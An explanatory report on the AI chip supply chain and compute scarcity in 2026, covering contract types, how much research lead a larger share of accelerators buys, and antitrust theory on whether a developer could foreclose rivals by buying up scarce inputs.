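# Chip allocation and compute scarcity: can a leading AI developer lock up supply, and can suppliers hold it back?

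## What stands between an AI developer's money and usable computing power?

Companies that train and run large AI models do most of that work on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another accelerator. The industry calls the computing power these chips provide "compute". A company with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. In 2026, buyers want considerably more compute than chipmakers can supply.

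While chips are scarce, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) might reserve so much of the supply that its rivals fall behind. Suppliers might prevent this by spreading their output over many customers. How plausible each outcome is depends on the chain of companies that make accelerators and put them to work, because a developer can't use any computing power until every company in the chain has done its part.

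### From a chip design to a powered building

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory, so it sends each design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For most advanced accelerators, the foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC spends months building the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers, each of which yields a number of processor dies. Nvidia pays TSMC for the wafers, as do most designers of custom chips, the accelerators that a single cloud company or AI developer designs or commissions for itself, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium.

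A processor die can hold only a small fraction of a large model. The rest is stored beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked inside the accelerator so that data reach the processor quickly. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia buys from all three.

Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory into one accelerator. In CoWoS, TSMC's main version, processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin, densely wired layer, which rests on a base called a substrate. TSMC thus sells Nvidia both wafers and packaging, and one can run short while the other is plentiful. Nvidia has been adding packaging and substrate suppliers, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and abridged translation of Nvidia's November call with investors.

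The finished accelerators go to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and MSI, which mount them with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a whole rack that links 72 GPUs. Server makers sell to cloud companies, AI developers and other businesses, sometimes through firms that install the equipment. Waiting times at this step vary widely. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), one installer said Dell or MSI would quote 12 to 16 weeks for a project, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock at its own risk. A director at a larger reseller said ordinary business customers wait eight to twelve months before receiving any equipment.

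The last requirement is a data centre. The industry talks about "land, power and shell", where the shell is the building without its computers. On Nvidia's August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that buyers often have to secure these two or three years ahead. He put the full cost of a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at about $60 billion, with about $40 billion of that going to Nvidia if the equipment is Vera Rubin. Once a site is ready, the rest can go quickly. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

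The developer usually pays a cloud company, the cloud company pays a server maker or Nvidia, and Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers. Each step has a different lead time, from weeks for a server in stock to years for a site. A developer that raises $10 billion today can't turn it into compute this quarter unless somebody further up the chain ordered wafers, memory and electricity in advance.

### Why the scarcest input sets the output

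An accelerator needs all of its parts in fixed proportions. Extra processor dies can't stand in for missing memory, and neither is of any use without a powered rack. The number of accelerators that go into service is therefore the smallest of the numbers that each input would allow:

accelerators in service = min(dies, memory, packaging, server assembly, powered sites)

with each input counted in accelerators' worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accelerator takes two processor dies and eight stacks of memory, and that in some quarter the industry has the following.

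| Input | Available | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 accelerators |
| Memory stacks | 6,400,000 | 800,000 accelerators |
| Advanced packaging | 900,000 units | 900,000 accelerators |
| Server assembly | 1,100,000 places | 1,100,000 accelerators |
| Powered data-centre space | 850,000 places | 850,000 accelerators |

The industry can put only 800,000 accelerators to work because it has only enough memory for that many. Another 400,000 dies would add nothing. Enough memory for 100,000 more accelerators would add only 50,000, because there is powered space for only 850,000. Relieving one shortage exposes another close behind it, which is one reason shortages in the industry seem to move from one part to the next.

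The same arithmetic explains how a company could constrain the whole supply of accelerators by controlling a single input. If a buyer took 400,000 dies, enough for 200,000 accelerators, its rivals' output would stay at 800,000. If it instead took enough memory for 200,000 accelerators, their output would fall by a quarter, to 600,000, even if it bought no wafers. But the buyer would have to identify which input was the bottleneck, and do so again whenever the bottleneck moved.

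Real production is a little more flexible than the formula. Designers can build a chip with less memory, though it performs somewhat worse. Foundries raise their yield, the share of working dies on a wafer, and Huang named better yields as one source of extra supply for 2027. A shortage of memory prevents accelerators from being made, but a shortage of powered buildings only delays their use, because finished accelerators can be stored until a site opens. These adjustments are small over a quarter or two but matter much more over several years.

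### Owning, renting and designing one's own

A developer can buy accelerators and run them in a data centre that it owns or leases. It decides what runs on them and when, but it has to raise the capital and bear the loss if better chips make them obsolete. Capital is the main obstacle for most frontier developers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that these companies are growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". But some are moving towards ownership. In November, Kress said that one reason for Nvidia's growth was that frontier developers were starting to build their own data centres, according to 东方财富网.

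More often, AI developers rent computing power. They rent it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out accelerators. Hyperscalers accounted for about $60 billion of Nvidia's $108 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The remaining $47 billion came from neoclouds, industry and other businesses. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from roughly 3 a year earlier. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds when their own construction falls behind, so a developer may rent a chip from a hyperscaler that is itself renting it from a neocloud.

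A developer that rents from a cloud company avoids the building work and much of the up-front cost, but it depends on two decisions about allocation, meaning who receives scarce output, how much and when. Nvidia decides how many accelerators the cloud company gets, and the cloud company decides which of its customers get them. Google and Microsoft also have their own AI products to run on the same machines.

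A developer can also use its own chips. Google has done this for years with the TPU, and OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño. This frees the developer from Nvidia's allocation decisions and from paying part of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so its goods cost it about 25 cents to produce for each dollar of sales. But a custom chip still needs a foundry, packaging, memory and a powered building, and at several of those steps the developer competes with Nvidia for the same output. Asked about Jalapeño in August, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models, for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's handle every stage of the work in any cloud. Huang has an interest in saying this, but the flexibility has some value to a buyer because a chip that many others could use is easier to rent out or borrow against.

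Developers combine these routes. One developer may rent Nvidia GPUs from two clouds, own a third site and have a custom chip on order, so counting only the accelerators it has bought can badly understate the computing power it can use.

### What a promise of capacity binds each side to

News reports tend to describe any large deal as a developer "securing" compute, but the contracts differ in what happens if the buyer changes its mind. For example, a developer might want 100,000 accelerators from a cloud company next year, at $20,000 each for the year, or $2 billion in all (the figures are again invented).

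- A reservation obliges the cloud company to hold the capacity for the developer. What the developer owes if it never turns up depends on the contract. It may be a fee, or nothing.
- A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a stated amount in future. The developer owes the $2 billion once the cloud company delivers, and is in breach if it walks away. Companies make such promises at every step of the chain, and Nvidia itself had $390 billion of them outstanding to its suppliers in late October.
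- A prepayment moves the money forward. The developer might hand over $500 million now and have it credited against later bills. The supplier can spend the cash on new capacity, and the developer, which stands to lose the money if the supplier fails, can ask for an earlier place in the queue in return.
- Take-or-pay settles what happens to capacity that nobody uses. If the developer needs only 60,000 of the accelerators, it still pays the full $2 billion.

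One contract can contain several of these. A purchase commitment may come with a prepayment, and a rental with a take-or-pay clause is close to a purchase commitment.

A contract's terms matter more than its headline value in judging how firmly a buyer has locked up supply. If the buyer can cancel a reservation for free, the reservation is weak evidence of how much computing power it will take. Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer can still hoard capacity, but it must pay full price for machines it leaves idle. It therefore has every reason to use them or, if the contract allows, sublet them.

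Take-or-pay commitments also affect who can borrow. Lenders to a neocloud usually want one customer to commit to the whole building for years. In August, Nvidia described an alternative in which it makes the take-or-pay commitment itself, promising to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity whether or not anyone rents it. Banks lend against this guaranteed minimum revenue, and Nvidia takes a share of any rent above it. The neocloud can then rent the rest of the building to many tenants instead of one.

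Not every buyer prepays, even in a shortage. Nvidia gave some buyers with strong credit extra time to pay for large orders, which raised its customers' average payment time to 60 days in the quarter to July.

### How short supply is in 2026

On the August call, Kress said Nvidia expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal year 2028, which runs to January 2028 and so nearly matches calendar year 2027. Kress called this a "supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to far more growth. Kress said they implied "growth doubling", an ambiguous phrase that the analysts on the call took to mean revenue growth of 100%, and Huang answered them on that basis.

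Martin put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts then expected Nvidia to take in about $411 billion in the current fiscal year. Growth of 70% would bring that to $699 billion and growth of 100% to $822 billion. The difference of $123 billion is consistent with Martin's estimate.

On November 17, Kress, then interim chief executive, raised Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue-growth outlook to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Huang had resigned five days earlier and returned on November 23, when Nvidia announced a unanimous board vote to reinstate him (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In the Chinese translation of the call, Kress credits the higher outlook partly to more help from suppliers. If demand was still at the August figure, the gap on the same base would have narrowed to about $103 billion.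 On December 1, Kress repeated the 75% outlook and said that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*).

Supply is growing very fast, but demand is growing faster. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, 103% more than a year before. The August figures mean that Nvidia could fill about 85% of what its customers said they wanted (170 parts in 200), and the November figure raises that to 87 or 88%. If one buyer accounted for a fifth of the demand and Nvidia filled its orders completely, then on the August figures everyone else would get about 81% of what they wanted instead of 85%, which would hurt them but not severely.

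The percentages measure revenue, not chips, and Nvidia is raising its prices from the first quarter of fiscal 2028. If the average price rose by 10%, revenue growth of 75% would mean only 59% more goods. The demand figure may also be too high, because forecasts aren't binding and buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Nvidia also gains when its suppliers believe that demand is enormous, because they then build more capacity. Huang said that the suppliers had heard the same numbers as the investors.

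Rents suggest the same thing and are harder to inflate than forecasts. According to 东方财富网's translation, cloud companies were renewing multi-year leases on Hopper, a GPU two generations old, at up to twice the original price, even though old chips normally get cheaper. The rent for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. These figures also come from Nvidia, and "up to twice" is the top of a range, but they are consistent with the long delivery times that resellers described to Martin.

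Memory is the input Nvidia most clearly described as in short supply. In August, Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory", with prices higher than Nvidia had expected and still rising. As a result, Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to a low of 71–72% around the end of 2026, then settle at 72–73% once its own price increases took effect. This fits the scarcest-input rule, since whoever sells the part that runs out first can charge more for it.

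Nvidia was less specific about constraints other than memory. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, suggesting data-centre power and buildings, memory and foundry wafers, he declined and said that "our entire supply chain is challenged". In November Kress said that demand for ordinary processors, which AI agents use heavily, far exceeded supply. Kress also said that the 75% outlook took account of whether customers would have data centres ready and could raise the money. Some of the gap between 75% and 100% may therefore be due to buyers' own limits, and more chips alone would not close it.

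In August, Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until its 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028. A seller's forecast can't rule out an earlier glut, but companies now signing contracts for 2027 are assuming a shortage.

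## How much of a lead can a larger share of the chips buy?

Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. A developer that gets more chips than its rivals before then could build on the advantage. A better model earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute helps produce the next model.

So far this loop has produced plenty of money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and spending, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the prospectus for its share sale. It also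 had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kress warned in August that frontier developers were outgrowing their credit, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on their compute.

### Spending more when supply is fixed

Scarcity interferes with the step from money to compute. Chipmakers can't add much output within a year, so extra spending mostly raises the price. Suppose that suppliers simply sold to the highest bidder (they don't always, for reasons that come later). Each developer's share of the new chips would then equal its share of the spending:

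share of new supply = own spending / everyone's spending

If every buyer doubled its budget, the price would double and nobody would get an extra chip. To gain share, a developer has to raise its spending by more than the others do. Suppose a developer accounts for $20 of every $100 spent on new chips and wants to double its share to 40%. If the others don't change their budgets, it must spend about $53, which is 40% of the new $133 total. The price rises by a third, so the developer pays 2.7 times as much for twice as many chips, and everyone else gets a quarter fewer chips for the same money. If the others respond by spending more, the developer has to spend even more.

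Anthropic's third quarter looks a little like this. Its compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Mowshowitz cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies a compute bill of about $9.7 billion. The bill grew by roughly 74% in three months, while revenue grew by 45%. Higher prices probably explain only part of this difference. Anthropic was also paying for research, which brings in no revenue in the quarter when it takes place.

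### What old chips rent for

If supply could respond quickly to price, old accelerators would get cheaper every year. Nvidia releases a much faster chip about every two years and raises the price by less than the gain in performance, so an hour on an old chip should lose value as new ones arrive.

One-year rents for the H100, Nvidia's main Hopper-generation chip, fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that if new chips were in ample supply, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). Instead, he had seen AI developers sign two- and three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over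 five years, so an owner renting it out at $2.40 makes about $1 an hour.

Patel didn't name the buyers, and $2.40 was the highest price he reported. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that hourly GPU prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Nvidia's account of Hopper leases renewing at up to double the old price is also consistent with this.

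Buyers would pay this much for an old chip only if they couldn't get enough new ones. So although the world's stock of AI compute was roughly tripling each year, chip output couldn't rise any faster when prices did. On the demand side, Patel argues that a chip's rent now depends on what the chip can earn. An H100 produces more and better text running GPT-5.4 than running GPT-4, so better models have made every chip more valuable, including the old ones.

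The rise doesn't affect all developers equally. Most computing power is under contract for years at a time, and at CoreWeave, contracts longer than three years cover over 98% of it. A developer that signed early keeps paying the old price, while one that needs capacity at short notice bids for whatever is left. So the $2.40 reflects what a late buyer pays to catch up, but it is a poor guide to what developers pay on average.

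Expensive compute may also favour whoever has the best model. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed to a known effect in economics, in which adding the same cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. Suppose two models each use $2 of compute for a job, and their developers charge $3.50 and $2.50. The better model costs 40% more. If the compute goes up to $3 and both developers pass on the increase, the prices become $4.50 and $3.50, and the premium shrinks to 29%. This works only if the two models use similar amounts of compute, because if the better model needs twice as much, its cost rises by twice as much.

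### From a share of new chips to a share of all chips

A developer's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing power that it can use. It changes more slowly than the developer's share of new chips, because the old chips stay in service:

compute next year = compute kept from this year + (share of new supply × new supply)

A leader's share of the world's chips can change faster when more of those chips are new. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate, so at 2.5-fold a year a stock of 100 units becomes 250 after one year and 625 after two. If a leader starts with 20% of that stock and takes 40% of new supply for two years, and nobody retires any chips, its share rises to about 37%.

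| | World stock | New supply | Leader's compute | Leader's share | Leader's compute if it had stayed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| After one year | 250 | 150 | 80 | 32% | 50 |
| After two years | 625 | 375 | 230 | 37% | 125 |

The leader ends with about 37% of the world's compute, 1.84 times what it would otherwise have had (230 against 125). In a market growing 2.5-fold a year, a developer that keeps its share constant gets the same increase in about eight months. Doubling its share of new supply for two years has therefore put the leader about eight months ahead of where it would have been.

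The gap to a rival may be wider, depending on which buyers get fewer chips. Suppose a rival also started with 20%, and the leader's extra chips come from all other buyers in proportion to their shares. The rival's share of new supply falls from 20% to 15%, and it ends with 99 units instead of 125. The leader then has 2.3 times as much as the rival, which is about 11 months of market growth. If the extra chips come only from buyers who don't train frontier models, the rival still ends with 125 units and the gap stays at eight months.

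The possible gain is also limited, because a developer can't have more than all the compute in the world. A developer with share s can have at most 1/s times the compute it would have had by keeping that share, so larger developers have less to gain. Starting from 20%, the most a developer can gain is a factor of five, or 21 months of market growth. Starting from 40%, it is a factor of 2.5, or one year. Reaching the limit would also be slow. If the leader in the example bought every new chip for two years, it would still have only 87% of the stock.

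The same purchases give the leader a longer lead when the total stock of chips grows more slowly. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, the leader would end with a smaller share, 31%, but its advantage would equal 13 months of growth. Fast growth also shrinks a lead quickly once the leader stops buying a larger share of new chips. If the leader went back to 20% of new supply after the second year, its share of the stock would drop from 37% to 27% within a year.

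### How much compute each developer has

No developer is close to the starting point of this example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five developers at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents. This unit is the number of H100s that would match the developer's mix of chips in 8-bit calculations per second, on paper. The last column divides the middle estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for all the AI compute then in operation.

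| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together the five had about 38% of the world total. That total, 16 million, assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. If the delay is two quarters, the total drops to about 12 million, OpenAI's share rises to 15%, and the five's combined share rises to about half. The rest of the world's compute runs smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and systems such as those that choose which posts and ads people see.

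The estimates count the compute each developer uses, which can differ widely from what its parent company or cloud provider owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents much of that to other companies or uses it for other products, and DeepMind probably had less than half of Google's compute. That is why the range for DeepMind is so wide.

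OpenAI's figure is the most reliable for any developer that rents most of its compute. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, starting with a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's custom chips.

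On the middle estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, a lead equal to five months of market growth. The lead has probably shrunk since. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's growth at threefold a year, compared with Anthropic's fourfold, and puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter. Patel expected each company to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of the year, with OpenAI slightly ahead.

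Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to be taking close to 40% of new supply. In May, Epoch AI expected both to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's stock tripled. On those figures, OpenAI would take about 16% of the new supply and Anthropic about 11%, and they would end the year with 15% and 10% of the stock.

Their combined share could still become large if they kept this up. Epoch AI considered a simple case where the two start with a combined 20% and quadruple each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, but in the fifth year they would need about 95% of all new chips. Well before then, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could expand. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.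 Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Research and customers share the same chips

A developer can't put all of its compute into better models, because it also needs compute for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 a larger share went to research, and most of that was for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so training took about 60% of the combined total.

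If the companies divided their chips the same way as their money, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had about 710,000. That would be a ratio of 1.2 to 1, smaller than the ratio between their totals.

During a shortage, gaining customers can leave a developer with less compute for research. Patel considered a case in which Anthropic adds $60 billion of annual revenue over ten months. At the profit margins reported at the time, serving those customers would take about $40 billion of compute a year, or four gigawatts. That is nearly three times Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025, and it includes nothing extra for research. If chips were freely available, the revenue would pay for both customer service and research compute. In a shortage, a developer may have to turn customers away or slow its research.

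A developer that doubles its total compute can end up with much less than double the compute for research. Suppose it has 100 units and uses half of them for research. It doubles its total to 200, but its customers now need 140. Research gets the remaining 60, a gain of 20%.

The age of the chips also matters. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. New chips are better at serving customers than their H100-equivalents suggest, so a developer with a large share of the newest chips could meet its customers' demand with fewer of them and have more left for research.

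### Does research run short of chips or of researchers?

Researchers disagree about how much faster a team works when it gets more chips. They have mostly argued about this while debating whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off very rapid progress without new hardware, a "software intelligence explosion". Such systems would supply a vast amount of research labour, but a shortage of chips for testing ideas might hold them back.

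Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has argued that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop such an explosion in its early stages, because large numbers of capable AI researchers could choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. The opposing view is that some experiments have to be run at nearly full scale, however clever the researchers are.

Economists describe the disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight,

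research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. The table applies the formula to the leader from the earlier example, which has 1.84 times the compute it would otherwise have, and assumes that all the extra compute goes to research. Each entry is the leader's research output divided by that of a rival without the extra compute. The values of σ are illustrations, not estimates.

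| Research labour | Substitutes (σ = 2) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both, in balance with the rival's compute | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| 100 times as much for both | 1.07 | 1.82 |
| All done by AI, in proportion to each developer's chips | 1.84 | 1.84 |

While labour and compute are in balance, it hardly matters whether they are substitutes or complements, because the leader does about 30 to 40% more research either way. It matters a great deal once AI makes labour abundant. If they are substitutes, the leader's extra chips add only 7% to its research, and a rival could catch up with 7% more labour, perhaps by making its AI researchers slightly more efficient. If they are complements, the leader does 82% more research. The rival can't catch up by adding labour, because even unlimited labour would only double its output from the balanced starting point, while the leader's has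 gone up 3.6 times.

The last row complicates Davidson's side of the argument, because AIs doing research also run on chips. If AIs do all the research work, a developer with more chips also has more researchers, and its advantage is the full 1.84 whatever σ is. The two views still differ on whether a rival with better software could make up for having fewer chips. It could if labour and compute are substitutes, but would struggle if they are complements.

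The best-known attempt to measure σ produced conflicting results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first version, compute and labour were substitutes. The second took account of the size of the leading models, since a full-scale experiment needs more compute as models grow, and in that version they were complements. The result therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, which is the point in dispute. The data also cover only four companies and stop in 2024, when people still did nearly all of the research.

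Later work has separated the possible bottlenecks but hasn't settled which one is the actual constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, human labour and data. A shortage of any of them can slow progress. Extra chips therefore help a leading developer only if it can move them to whichever use is holding its research back, and they help little if the shortage is of people or data.

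*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, only some of which AI can do. Running more AI researchers speeds up those tasks, but the human ones then limit progress until more capable models can take them over. A leader with many chips but models no better than its rivals' would soon stop gaining. However, the paper's model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether the leader would gain more by using its chips there.

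A lead in chips probably speeds up research, though by less than the ratio of chips suggests while people still do an important part of the work. The lead may matter more as AI takes over that work, which Anthropic evidently expects to happen. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

With today's gaps in compute, other things have mattered more than chips. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026, its revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year, while You and Bye put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's initial lead in compute didn't keep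 it ahead, though this isn't a clean test because Anthropic was adding compute quickly during those months.

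## When does buying up a scarce input shut rivals out?

In the earlier example, the leader's advantage over a rival grew from about eight months to eleven when some of its extra chips would otherwise have gone to the rival. Economists call this kind of harm foreclosure. A company forecloses its rivals when it denies them an input they need, or makes it more expensive for them, so that they compete less well.

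Much of the theory grew out of American antitrust cases about railways, aluminium and petrol stations, in which judges had to decide whether a large purchase was ordinary business or an attempt to cripple competitors. This is hard to decide for chips too, because a developer that buys every accelerator it can get may harm its rivals whether or not it means to.

### Why a buyer might want its rivals to pay more

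Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a company can often do better by raising its competitors' production costs than by predatory pricing, the best-known way to destroy a competitor. Predatory pricing means selling at a loss until the competitor gives up and then raising prices. The predator usually loses money faster than its smaller victim does, and it may never earn the money back. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. As soon as its costs go up, the rival sells less, and the other company can raise its own price or take over the lost customers. A company can also make the strategy hard to reverse, for instance with a long contract, so rivals have reason to believe it will last.

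Buying up an input tends to raise its price for the buyer as well. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant company faces many small rivals, and the strategy pays if the market price of the product rises by more than the dominant company's average cost. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the model implies that

rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost × s / (s + d)

Suppose the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, goes up by $1. If a $1 price increase would lead rivals to supply 3 million more units and customers to buy 1 million fewer, the price rises by 75 cents. If the dominant company's average cost has gone up by only 40 cents, it earns 35 cents more on every unit, even though it is paying more for the input.

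Long contracts can create this difference between one company's average cost and another's marginal cost. When rents rise, a developer that signed early loses little and may even gain, because a rival that needs to expand pays the new rent on every additional chip.

### When does a purchase harm rivals?

A buyer that ties up a supplier doesn't necessarily create a shortage for everyone else. American courts used to reason that it did, and *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) explains the mistake. Suppose four developers each buy 25 of the 100 accelerators on sale, and one of them signs an exclusive contract for its 25. The contract takes 25 accelerators off the open market, but it also removes a buyer who wanted 25, so the other three developers still have 75 to share and are no worse off.

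The size of a reservation is therefore a poor measure of harm. A developer that reserves chips it would have bought anyway makes its own supply more certain, and this harms rivals only if it takes more than that.

Krattenmaker and Salop describe several ways in which a buyer can raise its rivals' costs:

- It can tie up the cheapest suppliers, which forces rivals to use more expensive or less efficient ones.
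- It can buy more of the input than it needs and so drive up the price of the rest. Krattenmaker and Salop call this overbuying.
- It can pay suppliers to refuse its rivals, or to charge them more, without necessarily buying anything itself.
- It can tie up so many suppliers that the few left over stop competing on price. HBM is an obvious candidate: if one buyer had exclusive contracts with two of the three main makers, everybody else would face something close to a monopolist.

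Krattenmaker and Salop propose that a court ask whether any such deal substantially raises rivals' costs, and whether this allows the buyer to raise its own prices above the competitive level.

To answer the first question, they calculate what fraction of the supply once open to rivals is gone. If the leader from the earlier example moves from 20% to 40% of new chips, it takes 20 of the 80 that rivals used to share, or 25%. As a rule of thumb, the price rivals pay for the input rises by the same percentage, and their total costs rise by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of their costs. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so suppose compute makes up 60% of a rival's costs. Those costs would then rise by about 15%. The rule assumes that no new supply appears and that buyers cut their purchases in proportion to the price. It also understates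 the effect of large changes. Losing a quarter of the supply would actually raise the price by a third and total costs by 20%.

Krattenmaker and Salop suggest a 5% rise in rivals' costs as one possible threshold for when buying up an input shuts rivals out, borrowing the figure from the US government's merger guidelines. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI would take about 16% of new supply in 2026. A buyer with that share would have to increase it to about 23% to raise rivals' costs by 5%, which a fast-growing developer could do. But the calculation covers only compute that rivals have yet to buy. Chips they already hold under long contracts would cost them no more than before.

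The effect also depends on which of the rivals' costs go up. The cost of running a model rises with each customer served, so more expensive inference compute immediately forces a rival to charge more or sell less. Training is closer to a fixed cost, which a developer pays once regardless of how many customers it has. If only training becomes more expensive, a rival doesn't have to change its prices, but it may train a smaller model or stop trying to build frontier models.

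Krattenmaker and Salop expect rivals to compete hardest for inputs that are fixed costs. An airline that needs a gate to serve an airport would pay up to the whole value of its future profits there to get one. A developer that needs a minimum number of chips to train its next model is in much the same position, and will outbid others for those chips even if it must then cut spending on everything else.

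The second question is needed because a company can hurt a competitor without hurting competition. Liebeler, a critic of Krattenmaker and Salop's proposal, pointed out that by the 1980s American courts usually rejected claims from companies that could show only harm to themselves. In AI, a leader might price every small developer out of the market for chips and still be unable to raise its own prices, because Google, Anthropic or Meta could serve the customers those developers lost. The leader could raise prices only if the remaining developers were also short of compute, or preferred higher prices to more customers.

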